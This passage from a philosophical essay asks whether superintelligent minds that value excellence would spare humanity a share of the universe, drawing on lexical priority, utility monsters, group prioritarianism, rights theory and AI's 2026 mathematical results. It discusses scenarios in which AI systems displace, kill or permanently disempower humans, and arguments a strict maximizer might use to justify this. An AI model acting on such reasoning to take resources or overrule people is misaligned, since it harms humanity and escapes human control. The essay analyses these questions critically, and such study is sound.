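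Exact ties in expected excellence will almost never happen, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance that an apparently useless planet will turn out to be useful is enough to break the tie. All the zero-loss cases therefore require near-impossible certainty, except the one in which humans add excellences of their own.

The same sensitivity can also work in our favour. Let p be the chance that greater minds succeed in filling the universe with excellence if humans remain, and q the chance if they remove us. Let c be the fraction of excellence lost by keeping us. If failure would produce no excellence, a lexical perfectionist should keep humans if:

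p(1 − c) > q

If keeping humans causes a month's delay, c is about one part in 60 billion, so we would have to improve the chance of success by only slightly more than that proportion. We might notice a mistake, such as galaxies full of achievements that no one is conscious of, or start again if the greater minds destroyed themselves. But we might also reduce the chance of success by building a rival superintelligence, as Soares fears. Humanity's survival would therefore depend on the net effect, which nobody can estimate to one part in 60 billion.

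Even if keeping humans were worthwhile on balance, letting us flourish might not be. A few hundred people in a shelter might be an adequate reserve, and so might frozen embryos or a second group of machines. A reserve on Earth would also become less useful once greater minds had settled thousands of galaxies, because few accidents could destroy all of those minds.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* that theories that rank one good absolutely above others have no reasonable way to deal with risk, and that they become absurdly impractical if every tiny chance counts. Nebel adapts an example Huemer used against Parfit's perfectionism. One charity is certain to provide small benefits to millions of people, while an art school has some chance of training geniuses who would otherwise go unrecognized. If every chance counts, we should fund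 the art school however unlikely it is to succeed. If only certainty counts, the higher good will almost never affect a real decision, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining option is to ignore chances below some threshold. Huemer objects that two acts can each carry a chance below the threshold while the pair carries a chance above it. Suppose a court may punish anyone who has no more than a 5% chance of being innocent. It could punish two defendants who each have a 4% chance, even though there is a 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent.

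Smith nevertheless defends a threshold, building on Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk*. He proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it is improbable enough. With a threshold of 0.00000002, they may drive to the pharmacy.

This would help humans if only the greatest achievement counts. The chance that the Milky Way would have produced it is one in 20 billion, far below Smith's illustrative threshold. If greater minds may ignore that chance, they may treat giving us the galaxy as no loss, and human good can decide the matter. The small size of the human share matters here because that share is also the chance that the greatest achievement would have come from it. Humans could have almost 400 galaxies before the chance reached the threshold. But if a hundred groups each asked for 300 galaxies, each request would fall below the threshold while the total would be 75 times the threshold,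 which is Huemer's problem again.

Smith recognizes that ignoring small probabilities could make the framework unstable, so he proposes ignoring outcomes only if they are abnormal, not merely improbable. This would remove the advantage for humans, since the Milky Way producing the greatest achievement would be no more abnormal than any other galaxy doing so. Ignoring small chances also doesn't address small but certain losses, such as the fraction of a galaxy lost to a month's delay.

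Lazar and Lee-Stronach's *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that ordinary expected utility theory can handle the problem. One way, which Smith describes, is to let each further headache matter less, so that the total never becomes as bad as a death. The 1,000-unit example has the same structure. Suppose humanity is worth 900 units and threatens the excellence of all 20 billion galaxies. Removing humans would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than 900 in 20 billion, or about 4.5 in 100 million.

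If Christiano's estimate is right, humans would have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously inconveniencing an advanced civilization, and so they would be safe. But abundance now counts against them, because the more galaxies there are to lose, the smaller the threat that would justify removing humanity.

### Bostrom's lexical preference

Bostrom uses lexical priority slightly differently when he discusses keeping the Milky Way for humans. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, he writes that anyone who prefers this option does not have "an unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly". He means putting permissible action above everything else a person wants, rather than putting excellence above human good.

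People can accept one of these priorities without the other. Someone who believes that excellence outranks human good absolutely might still keep the Milky Way for humans, because they care about things besides acting rightly. A person who would never knowingly act wrongly might also keep it, if they think human flourishing is worth a small loss of excellence. But anyone who accepts both priorities, and thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome, would have to refuse humans the Milky Way if letting them have it meant any loss of excellence, however many other galaxies there were.

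## Do perfectionist monsters lose their force when the trade-off is slight?

A perfectionist monster can have a claim to all resources even if excellence does not take absolute priority over human good. It only has to turn resources into excellences so efficiently that, on a theory that weighs the two, giving it the resources is always better. Philosophers have used such monsters both as objections to theories and as warnings about the future, and abundance affects the warnings much more than the objections.

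Nozick objected that utilitarianism would approve of sacrificing everyone to a utility monster. The objection doesn't depend on whether such a monster will ever exist, or on how many resources there are. Suppose a perfectionist theory implies that if humans and greater minds had only one planet between them, the humans should die. The theory would still imply this if we discovered 20 billion other galaxies, though anyone would be less likely to have to act on it.

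In *Building a better utility monster*, the economist Dourado gives the usual reply that no such creature exists, so utilitarians can accept Nozick's conclusion "with no real-world consequences". Shulman and Bostrom think such creatures could exist, which makes the thought experiment a warning for non-utilitarians too. Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to public aid and natural resources. If they also reproduced quickly, those claims would be effectively unlimited.

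With abundant resources, greater minds would have to give up only about a billionth of the reachable universe to spare us. Someone who values excellence but also cares about people could easily accept that loss. A strict maximizer would still take the last billionth, so the warning about perfectionist monsters still holds for anyone who has to live alongside strict maximizers.

A slight trade-off may strengthen the objection. A theory seems harder to defend if it justifies killing eight billion people to increase the amount of excellence by a billionth than if it justifies killing them to double it. A maximizer could answer, as Häggström did about the Milky Way, that a billionth of an enormous total is still enormous.

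Shulman and Bostrom also report the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create such beings, because they would have a dominant claim to resources once they existed. Not creating them would protect humans, but a perfectionist would have to give up the highest excellences.

### Can anyone imagine the monster?

Parfit (1984) distinguishes deeply impossible cases, which would require a major change in the laws of nature, from cases that are only technically impossible. He considers Nozick's monster deeply impossible. In this case, billions of people live on starvation rations, and a small fraction of the monster's resources would rescue them. Parfit argues that for the monster to do more good with that fraction, its life must be millions of times better than the best life we know. Its life would compare to ours as ours do to those of barely conscious creatures, and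 he thinks we cannot imagine a life that good "even in the dimmest way".

Abundance makes this harder still, because the smaller the human share, the more good a single monster must be capable of to deserve it. If value is proportional to resources, a being that would do more good than humanity with the last billionth of the universe must be capable of more than a billion times as much good as all of humanity. That is about 8 × 10¹⁸ times as much as one person.

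But Parfit's own substitute for the monster, an enormous population he calls Z, has no such difficulty. Its members have lives barely worth living, but there are so many of them that they have the most well-being in total. We can imagine one drab life, and we can imagine a great many. Z is only technically impossible, since all it would require is enough resources of the right kind.

A perfectionist would value a population of accomplished minds, but not one of drab lives. If each mind achieved as much as an average person, a civilization with 20 billion galaxies would need only 400 million minds in each galaxy to achieve a billion times as much as humanity. The monster we might face is therefore more likely to be a population than a single giant mind. Some experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected developers to favour many smaller or simpler systems, which are cheaper and easier to manage.

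In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa doubts that the single monster is harder to imagine than the vast population, since we cannot really picture that many people either. We can still grasp the thought that no number of drab lives would be enough, and likewise that no amount of well-being in one life would be enough. The monster could even live a fairly ordinary good life, if it lasted long enough and each further year added as much value as the last. The perfectionist equivalent is a mathematician who never dies and never runs out of problems.

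Parfit also suggests a reply for utilitarians. If we really could imagine the monster, it would seem god-like, and we might doubt our right to equality with it, just as we deny that lower animals have a right to equality with us. He thinks this reply has some force, but that even a deeply impossible case partly tests a theory. The reply is less persuasive when the trade-off is slight. The being would be just as god-like with a billionth less, so although awe might be a reason to let it have most of the universe, it is a poor reason to let it have our planet too.

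### The claim to the last unit

Dourado describes the monster as having increasing marginal utility of wealth, which means that each extra dollar does it more good than the one before. But even if each unit of resources did it less good than the one before, the monster would still get everything as long as the last unit did more good in its hands than in anyone else's.

Suppose humans need one unit of resources to survive, and their survival is worth 100. One monster gets 1,000 from every unit. Another gets 1,000 from its first unit, 500 from its second, 333 from its third, and so on.

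| Units in the universe | Worth of the last unit to the constant monster | Worth of the last unit to the declining monster | Worth of one unit to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 |

If each monster already has five units, either would produce more value from another unit than the humans would. At 20 units, the declining monster would produce less value from another unit than the humans would, and at a million it would produce almost none. The constant monster would produce more than the humans however many units it already had. Abundance protects humans only by reducing the value of another unit to whoever would otherwise get it, so a theory on which that value never falls needs some other reason to stop giving units to the monster.

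One possible reason is satiation, meaning that past some point the monster gains almost nothing from having more. *Negative Utility Monsters* describes a common version in which a person's well-being has an upper limit, so benefits to one individual can never outweigh great harms to a great many. This answers the case of a single giant mind but not that of a population, because the number of minds has no such limit. To answer both, a perfectionist would have to cap the total value of excellence. But someone who thinks another great discovery would add hardly anything has much less reason to want to fill the universe with greater minds.

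Another is prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Stroppa develops a version meant to rule out monsters. It adds up g(w) for every individual, where w is well-being and g rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. Stroppa argues that without some such ceiling, most theories imply that for any population, however large and happy, a single sufficiently well-off monster existing alone would be better. Because the monster exists alone, nobody has died to make room for it and nobody is poorer than it is, so appealing to rights or adding more galaxies would not make the conclusion easier to accept.

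A drawback of Stroppa's view is that, for any gain to a badly off person, there is some level of well-being such that no gain to someone at that level, however large, would matter more. Stroppa replies that prioritarians already accept something almost as strong. Suppose a gain to one person always matters more than a gain 1% larger to someone sufficiently better off. If we apply this 1,389 times, moving to a better-off person each time, the original gain matters more than a gain over a million times larger to the last person.

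If we count excellence in this way instead of well-being, a beginner's progress on the piano could matter more than anything a great enough composer might still write. Perfectionists who care most about the highest excellences would say the composer's work matters more. This method would also fail to protect humans from a population of greater minds, since each new mind adds its own g(w) to the total, and ten minds near the ceiling add more than one human does.

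### Priority for groups

In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong tries to repair this by giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. Hong assumes that only well-being has value and that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Hong doesn't think these assumptions are obviously true, but wants to give people who accept them a reason to oppose replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries, or "supers".

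Most theories that share the assumptions give them no such reason. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten supers, each with 100 times as much well-being. In a world of 100 humans, replacing one of them with ten supers raises both total and average well-being, and ordinary prioritarians would also count it as an improvement. The same is true of each further replacement, until there are 1,000 supers and no humans.

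To block this, Hong treats the well-being of a group as something that matters in its own right. In one of the paper's examples, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would keep the bears. Hong suggests this is because the bears are the worse-off group.

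The value of a world with supers and humans is then:

O(X) = g(w_s(x_s)) + g(w_h(x_h))

Here x_s and x_h are the percentages of all resources that go to supers and humans, and w_s and w_h turn those percentages into each group's total well-being. The function g rises more and more slowly, so the more well-being a group already has, the less an extra unit counts.

In Hong's main example, supers get 1,000 times as much well-being from resources as humans do, and g is the square root. The best division makes √(1000x_s) + √x_h as large as possible, where x_s + x_h = 100. At that point, moving a little more to either group would make no difference, so:

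√1000 / (2√x_s) = 1 / (2√x_h)

This gives x_s = 1000x_h, so humans get one part in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If supers were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the share that Hong notes in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

The total amount of resources doesn't affect these percentages, but it determines how many people each percentage can support. By Ord's count, 0.1% of the reachable universe is about 20 million galaxies. If the two groups shared only the resources that now sustain eight billion people, 0.1% would sustain eight million, and by the formula, it would be better to let everyone else die. Hong's theory provides for humanity as a group, but the group's share is large enough for all its members only when resources are abundant.

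The result also depends heavily on the choice of g, which Hong leaves open.

| How a group's well-being counts | Human share if supers are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if supers are a billion times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Raised to the power 0.9 | About 1 in 10²⁷ | About 1 in 10⁸¹ |
| Square root | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a billion |
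| Logarithm | Half | Half |

If g is a power function with exponent 0.9, a thousandfold advantage would leave humans with about 200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If g is the logarithm, they would get ten billion galaxies. Anyone who finds one of these shares absurd can choose a different g, but the theory gives no other reason to choose it.

It is also unclear what counts as a group. If everyone is a group of one, Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and supers form a single group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Hong suggests looking for differences that explain large gaps in well-being, such as the gap between humans and supers. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were 1,000 such groups, each 1,000 times as efficient as we are, the square root would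 give humans only a millionth.

Hong thinks we should identify the groups that matter partly by asking which transfers between them seem to be improvements. This rules out silly groups, such as people whose surnames begin with K. But it also means someone who sees no value in giving humans a share has no independent reason to count humans as a group that matters.

The formula can also count oppression as an improvement. Suppose a group has 1,000 units of well-being in total. If half its members oppress the other half, creating two groups with 500 and 490 units, the sum of the square roots rises from 31.6 to 44.5, even though there is less well-being. To avoid this result, Hong holds that we cannot rank worlds that contain different groups. The theory is therefore neutral about creating new groups, though it favours benefiting those that exist. Hong accepts that this also prevents the theory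 from ranking the world with oppression as worse.

Humans have already existed, so they are a group in every future open to us. If supers exist too, a future in which both live on is better than one in which the supers replace us. But a future in which supers never exist is neither better nor worse than either of these. Hong welcomes this, because it means we have no duty to create supers. For a perfectionist it is a serious problem, because it implies that the arrival of the greatest possible minds would not improve the world.

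A perfectionist could borrow the formula without the neutrality, and count each group's excellences instead of its well-being. Hong mentions that Hurka opened a paper with Thomas Aquinas's remark that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not necessarily better than an angel and a stone. A perfectionist who agreed would have a reason to keep some humans alongside the machines. But the same proof would then be worth more from a human than from a machine, simply because humans had proved less. If excellence is good in itself, it is hard to see why its value should depend on how much the group has already achieved.

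### Killing for atoms and competing for galaxies

Rights could also block the monster's claim, however much the last unit is worth to it. Shulman and Bostrom note that many rights-based theories regard giving one's own possessions to a super-beneficiary as admirable but not required, and taking other people's for that purpose as forbidden.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops a similar view in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). He considers the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. He points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would in theory do the same, to turn those atoms into pleasure. He thinks people often conflate the fear that such agents might kill us and take what we have with the fear that they might win control of the future and fill it with something worthless.

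Carlsmith argues that our moral traditions treat killing attackers very differently from killing bystanders to save yourself. Someone who breaks into your house to kill you has crossed a boundary, and you may do things in self-defence that would otherwise be wrong. If five people attack you, you may kill all five if you have to. But you may not run over five people in the road, even if that is the only way to reach hospital in time to save your life.

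Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who like paperclips, in order to consider the fear about the future on its own. They appeared in the 1960s, and they are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, but they mostly want to spend their money on making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own whole warehouses. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should treat this as their own business, as it does stamp collecting.

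Suppose these people are also cleverer and more productive than everyone else. They grow rich through honest trade and gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They still respect everyone's rights, and other people keep property that is ample by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

Carlsmith would still call turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips "a catastrophic waste of potential". But he thinks it is a different kind of loss from a massacre, because distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense. Competing for them is more like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land than like one country invading another.

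On this view, greater minds owe humans their share, and would owe it even if Earth were the only planet in the universe. They also owe it to humans to accept the delay that protecting Earth would cause. A civilization that slows its industry to avoid boiling our oceans is only meeting a duty not to harm others, like a factory owner who doesn't dump waste in the neighbours' houses.

But the view protects only what humans already have. It gives them no claim to the whole Milky Way, let alone the two million galaxies of Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, unless they settle or bargain for them. On this view, abundance matters because it lets greater minds have nearly everything they want without taking anything that belongs to us.

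### The perfectionist's answer

If we replace the paperclips in Carlsmith's example with theorems and symphonies, a perfectionist has little to object to, because the galaxies go to excellences, except for the resources humans hold. This perfectionist sees humans much as Carlsmith sees the paperclip lovers, as harmless people who spend what they have on things of little worth. Carlsmith thinks we should leave such people alone, and greater minds could reach the same conclusion about us.

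A perfectionist can accept this, because perfectionism is a view about what is good and doesn't imply that we may do anything to bring it about. Someone could believe that a universe without humans would contain more excellence, but that killing humans to get it would be wrong. But they must then sometimes leave the world worse than they could have made it.

Some perfectionists may want to avoid that drawback by deriving rights from excellence. They could argue, for example, that minds achieve more when others leave them free to carry out their own plans. But a right justified this way no longer holds when violating it would produce more excellence, as it would in the case of the perfectionist monster.

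Others may limit rights with a threshold, so that it is wrong to kill one person to save two but permissible to kill one to save a million. Carlsmith observes that this faces nearly the same problem as utilitarianism, because the amount at stake can easily exceed any threshold. Even a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy. The threshold could count only people we could save, not minds who would never exist, but a perfectionist who thinks that missing excellence makes the world worse would find this hard to accept. The threshold could instead be a fraction of everything at stake. A billionth would then fall far below it, and rights would hold because the trade-off was slight.

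A perfectionist could also ask why humans own the Earth, when all they did was evolve here. Carlsmith grants that ownership is difficult, and doesn't claim to know when something becomes someone's, or whether a society could tax rich paperclip makers to help poor people who prefer staples. Perhaps greater minds could tax humans too. If humans had claimed a galaxy, a heavy tax might leave them a single star, and it isn't obvious that this would violate their rights. But a tax that left them too little to live on would amount to killing them, so rights protect a small human share better than a large one.

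The unclaimed galaxies also may not be free for anyone to take. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagines our descendants working out what is right after millions of years of study, only to find that others have used up most of the universe. That might be a moral catastrophe, so Wei Dai would keep the galaxies in reserve until we know better. Perfectionists who are unsure which excellences matter have the same reason to wait. Carlsmith replies that the argument proves too much, since the programmers of a powerful AI could use it to justify keeping everything from the rest of humanity.

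Another commenter, tailcalled, points out that someone could make huge numbers of copies of the simplest being whose boundaries we have to respect. If deleting a copy is killing, and every copy needs hardware, the copies would have a right to whatever they ran on. This would be as much a problem for greater minds as for humans, because the copies could fill galaxies that the greater minds wanted for their own work.

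Finally, rights belong to individual people, not to humanity as a whole. If everyone now alive freely chose not to have children, nobody's rights would be violated, and greater minds could have the Earth once the last person had died. A perfectionist who would never harm anyone could still hope for this and try to persuade people to choose it. On Hong's theory, by contrast, once supers existed it would be worse for humanity to die out than to live on beside them, even if every human had agreed to die out.

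## Are there conflicts that no amount of resources can settle?

More resources can't settle every conflict, because some things people want can't be divided or duplicated. Galaxies can be shared because there are many of them and most are much alike. But even with twenty billion galaxies, two minds can't both be first to prove the same theorem, and there is only one Earth. Humans might also survive on their share without flourishing, if flourishing requires rank or power that the superintelligent minds have.

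### Being first

Economists call a good positional if its value to you depends on how you rank against others. Being first to prove a theorem is a clear example, and in the autumn of 2026 AI was the first to prove many theorems.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband had known her. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Three days later, Anthropic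 released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient algebraic computation, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The same day, three computer scientists posted a faster method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited the main ideas entirely to AI. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says Moshkovitz had spent about two years on that problem too.

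The wish to be first can also spoil good work. Alessandro Masullo had drafted a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis without AI, and colleagues hoped to bring him to Stanford for a year to polish it. Instead, Vakil released the unfinished draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Leo Torres recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours.

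Greater minds could perhaps leave some problems for us. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complains that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson calls reserving problems for humans untenable. He thinks it would serve mathematicians' careers rather than the public, that anyone is entitled to try a problem, and that nobody could enforce a ban. A civilization of greater minds might be able to enforce one, but whoever then solved a reserved problem would know that the most capable minds had agreed not to try it.

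There will always be more problems to solve. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, told a Harvard audience in November that mathematics is infinite and will always have a frontier, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. Greater minds couldn't examine every possible statement one by one. At Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations a second for each star, 10²³ stars would supply about 10⁸³ operations over 30 billion years, but there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-symbol strings in an alphabet of ten symbols. Humans could therefore always be first to discover something, though it would rarely be something anyone else had wanted to know.

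### What is left for human mathematicians?

A mathematician who could ask a machine for the answer but chooses not to is a little like Hurka's golfer, who could carry the ball to the hole but doesn't. The problem is as difficult as ever, so on Hurka's account solving it is still an achievement. Tao makes a similar choice. He advises students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose, and he gives most of his coding and literature searches to AI but does the mathematics himself. People also still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

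Mathematics is more than a game like golf, where the goal is trivial, because a mathematician who proves a new theorem tells the world something it didn't know. That part of the achievement disappears if a machine has already proved the theorem.

Understanding is different, because a machine's grasp of a proof doesn't reduce yours. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof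 must give humans insight to count as one. That seems too strong, since the code does establish that the theorem is true. But if knowledge is an excellence, knowing why the theorem is true is a further one that humans have yet to achieve.

In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), Tao argues that solving problems was only a proxy for deeper goals, and that the proxy worked while proofs were scarce. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he asks mathematicians to care less about being first and more about digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

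Resources can help people understand the ideas an AI produces. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines many research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of ideas from an AI. He expects every mathematician to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up, as weaker students always have, and he thinks the struggle is bearable if people share it. A society with abundant resources could support as many such groups as it liked, for as long as they needed.

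Mathematicians disagree about how much they have lost. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) found the tone of the community's responses generally positive, even before the October release. *What should we tell our students?* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) quotes an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and is now at "an utter loss", and advises carrying on studying. Some of the pain may be limited to one generation. Aaronson's son wasn't surprised to hear about the Riemann Hypothesis, and Aaronson wonders whether only people who grew up with human mathematics would be.

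People who can't bear to be outranked have a reason not to create greater minds. But this conflict gives greater minds no reason to displace us, because they already have the higher rank and gain nothing by removing us.

### When machines do everything better

Mathematicians now take some of their comfort from what AI can't do. Tao told his Harvard audience that it still can't write a good textbook. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a world with no such gaps, where technology has solved every practical problem, machines do every job better than people, and nothing requires human effort.

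Bostrom doesn't think such a life has to be empty. We don't regard childhood or retirement as a failure, though neither involves earning a living. People could still enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and set artificial goals, as players of games do. Other people are also a source of purpose, and much of the book is about this. For example, if a girl wants her father to teach her to swim, a better instructor can't take his place.

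He also asks whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the ways of being interesting. Abundance makes this problem worse, because the more minds there are, the harder it is for any of them to do something original.

A life can be good even if it compares poorly with others. Fin Moorhouse makes a related point about whole futures in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He says that a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world, even though it may sound barren, and that all its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

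Humans would no longer be needed in Bostrom's world. Sahai's main argument for training more mathematicians is that someone will have to understand what AIs propose. He imagines an AI that designs a fusion plant producing a terawatt of power by principles no human has thought of, and says he would want communities of humans to understand why it is safe before anyone built it. In Bostrom's world, another AI would check the design better than they could. Sahai calls leaving the decision to AIs a serious position, but objects that decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. His objection is about who decides, so it would stand even if every AI decision were good.

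### Safe, rich and powerless

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a future in which humans live well without power, and argues that this need not involve coercion. Physics governs everything we do, yet we don't say that it coerces us. A superintelligence could similarly let weaker minds make their own decisions and live with the consequences, and could even leave some problems unsolved so that people had challenges of their own. Farm animals suffer because we have a use for them, but a superintelligence would have no use for us and so wouldn't treat us that way.

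The comparison with physics is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence, unlike physics, could have preferences about us and change them. One commenter instead points to Jeff Bezos, who paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The very rich do sometimes save things they don't need, but the commenter fears that if a superintelligence saved us, we would have no say in where we went.

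In a footnote in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines an advanced civilization that arrives on Earth and wants to preserve its whole ecosystem, including the psychopaths and the death squads, because it would be a pity to lose such diversity. He is criticizing people who romanticize wild nature, but his example also shows how badly we could fare if a more advanced civilization kept us the way zookeepers keep animals. It would protect what it happened to like about us, whether or not we liked it ourselves.

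Perfectionists have their own reason to object to a future in which people have every important choice made for them. Hurka thinks a good life develops certain capacities, including planning, so even if these people were healthy, well informed and happy, they would be missing a large part of a good life, though a utilitarian might not count that as a loss.

Humans could govern themselves without having a say in everything. A human galaxy could have its own laws, elections and projects while greater minds governed the rest of the universe. Most people today have almost no influence over their own country, yet they still choose their work and their friends. Self-rule can be divided among regions much as resources can, and greater minds would give up very little by allowing it.

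Human dependence on a stronger protector is harder to remove. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, humans would be unfree under any protector strong enough to overrule them, even one that never did. A larger share of resources wouldn't help, because the protector could take back a large share as easily as a small one. It would help if humans had comparably powerful minds on their side, or if the protector could bind itself not to overrule them, though whether that protection would hold is a separate problem.

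Loh (2026) argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that humans must keep steering in every field, because no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. If he is right, we are unlikely to get back any power we give up, so we have to settle the conflict over control before minds greater than ours exist.

I would not expect every human to care equally about this.

Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a great future must be recognizably human in its values. On this view, a future in which AIs make the decisions may seem empty even if nobody in it does anything wrong. He contrasts it with Faggella's "worthy successor" view and thinks the two sides might be able to trade. A trade could satisfy people who mainly want their own part of the universe to stay human, but not those who want human values to guide all of it. Of the conflicts considered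 here, the one over self-rule is the most serious for human flourishing, because perfectionists themselves count self-rule as part of a good life and extra galaxies can't provide it.

### Values that need the whole universe

In some rankings of worlds, the presence of humans makes a world rank lower, however few resources they use. One example is a ranking by average excellence. Suppose there are N greater minds with an excellence of 1,000 each, and M humans with an excellence of 1 each. The average is (1,000N + M)/(N + M), which is below 1,000 whenever there are any humans. Resources don't appear in the formula, so humans would lower the average even if they lived on nothing. With eight billion humans and 8 × 10¹⁸ greater minds, the drop is about a millionth of a unit, and adding more greater minds makes it smaller but never removes it.

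This ranking is a poor guide for anyone who wants a universe full of excellence. Every mind below the average counts against a universe, including the weaker of the greater minds. Removing those minds raises the average, which leaves the weakest of the rest below it, and the process ends with only the very best minds left, perhaps just one. The ranking also supports killing less than it seems to. If the average covers the whole lives of everyone who ever exists, people now alive already count towards it, and cutting their lives short reduces what they achieve. The ranking would then favour preventing human births over killing anyone. The deaths of below-average people raise the average only if it is recalculated at each moment from the people then alive.

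Another such value is the ideal of a single perfect order, in which every part contributes to one design. A planet of quarrelling humans might spoil that design however little of the universe it took up, just as a short wrong note can spoil a piece of music.

Distance weakens this ideal. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that cosmic expansion will eventually end contact between clusters of galaxies. An order whose parts respond to each other can then be no larger than one cluster, and greater minds could build one in any cluster but ours. Humans would spoil such an order only for someone who thinks that a flaw in one cluster mars another with which it has no contact. The ideal also doesn't have to exclude lesser beings. Leibniz thought that the most perfect world combines the greatest variety with the greatest order, and such a world might have a place for us.

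Abundant resources won't change the mind of someone who holds either value strictly. But both views are unusual, and averaging would rule out most of the civilization that was supposed to replace us.

### Only one Earth

Greater minds could build a planet exactly like Earth, but it wouldn't be the one where humans evolved. After the early rush for industry, nearly everything they might want from the original could be shared with its inhabitants. They could study the biosphere, or honour the place their own history began, while people went on living there. Restoring Earth to its condition before humans, or removing every predator, would cause a conflict, but few of them would have a reason to insist on either.

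Humans are more likely to fight one another over Earth. Extra galaxies can't settle a dispute between two religions that want the same hill, and spreading into space could make access to Earth scarcer, even if superintelligent minds made no claim on it. Suppose humans spread through the Milky Way until a billion people lived around each of a hundred billion stars. If Earth could hold ten billion visitors at a time, giving everyone a single day there would take about 27 million years. A lottery might share out the visits fairly, but most people would never live on Earth.

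### What each could gain from the other

Coexistence may also have benefits that neither people nor AIs could easily get alone. In 2026, AIs mostly answered questions that people had asked. For example, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers, and an AI's proof of it last month (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*) added to the value of their question.

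Different kinds of mind may also find different things. Moshkovitz called the construction in the Unique Games proof "alien craziness", and still suspects there is another proof that uses a more natural construction. She added that we have a lot to learn from the aliens. If that other proof exists, mathematics would be richer for having both.

Greater minds could probably learn to imitate human taste, so variety alone is not a secure reason to keep humans. Traditions are harder to replace, because they depend partly on who carries them on. If the descendants of the people who built a village still sing its songs, a machine that sings them better is not continuing the same tradition. A perfectionist who counts living traditions as a distinct excellence would lose something by replacing the singers, but how much depends on the weight of that excellence relative to others.

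Some humans may want to become greater minds themselves, and the most direct answer to the conflict over rank is that people who hate being outranked could try to catch up. This would be displacement if others forced the change on them, or if the process destroyed a person and left a cleverer replacement. If people choose the change freely and survive it, nobody dies or loses what they live on, so it isn't displacement.

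How far people can grow, unlike self-rule, depends on resources. A share large enough only for Earth would keep people from growing very far. But *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also points out that only a limited amount of matter can be gathered around one star, and that signals would take years to cross a mind spread over several stars. If a fast-thinking mind can't usefully outgrow its star, everyone now alive could reach the largest useful size with eight billion stars, one each. That is about 8% of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and less than one part in a hundred billion of the stars within reach.

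Perfectionists would disagree about whether an enhanced person's life counts as human flourishing. On Hurka's broad version, the person's knowledge and achievements are good whatever the person's nature. On the narrow version, someone who changes their nature completely may no longer be developing what was human in them. People who agree with the narrow version can decline enhancement, but only if ordinary human life remains a good alternative. If declining meant living in a shelter or being the last person left in town, many would accept enhancement to avoid that.

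## Would a human share be granted, and would it last?

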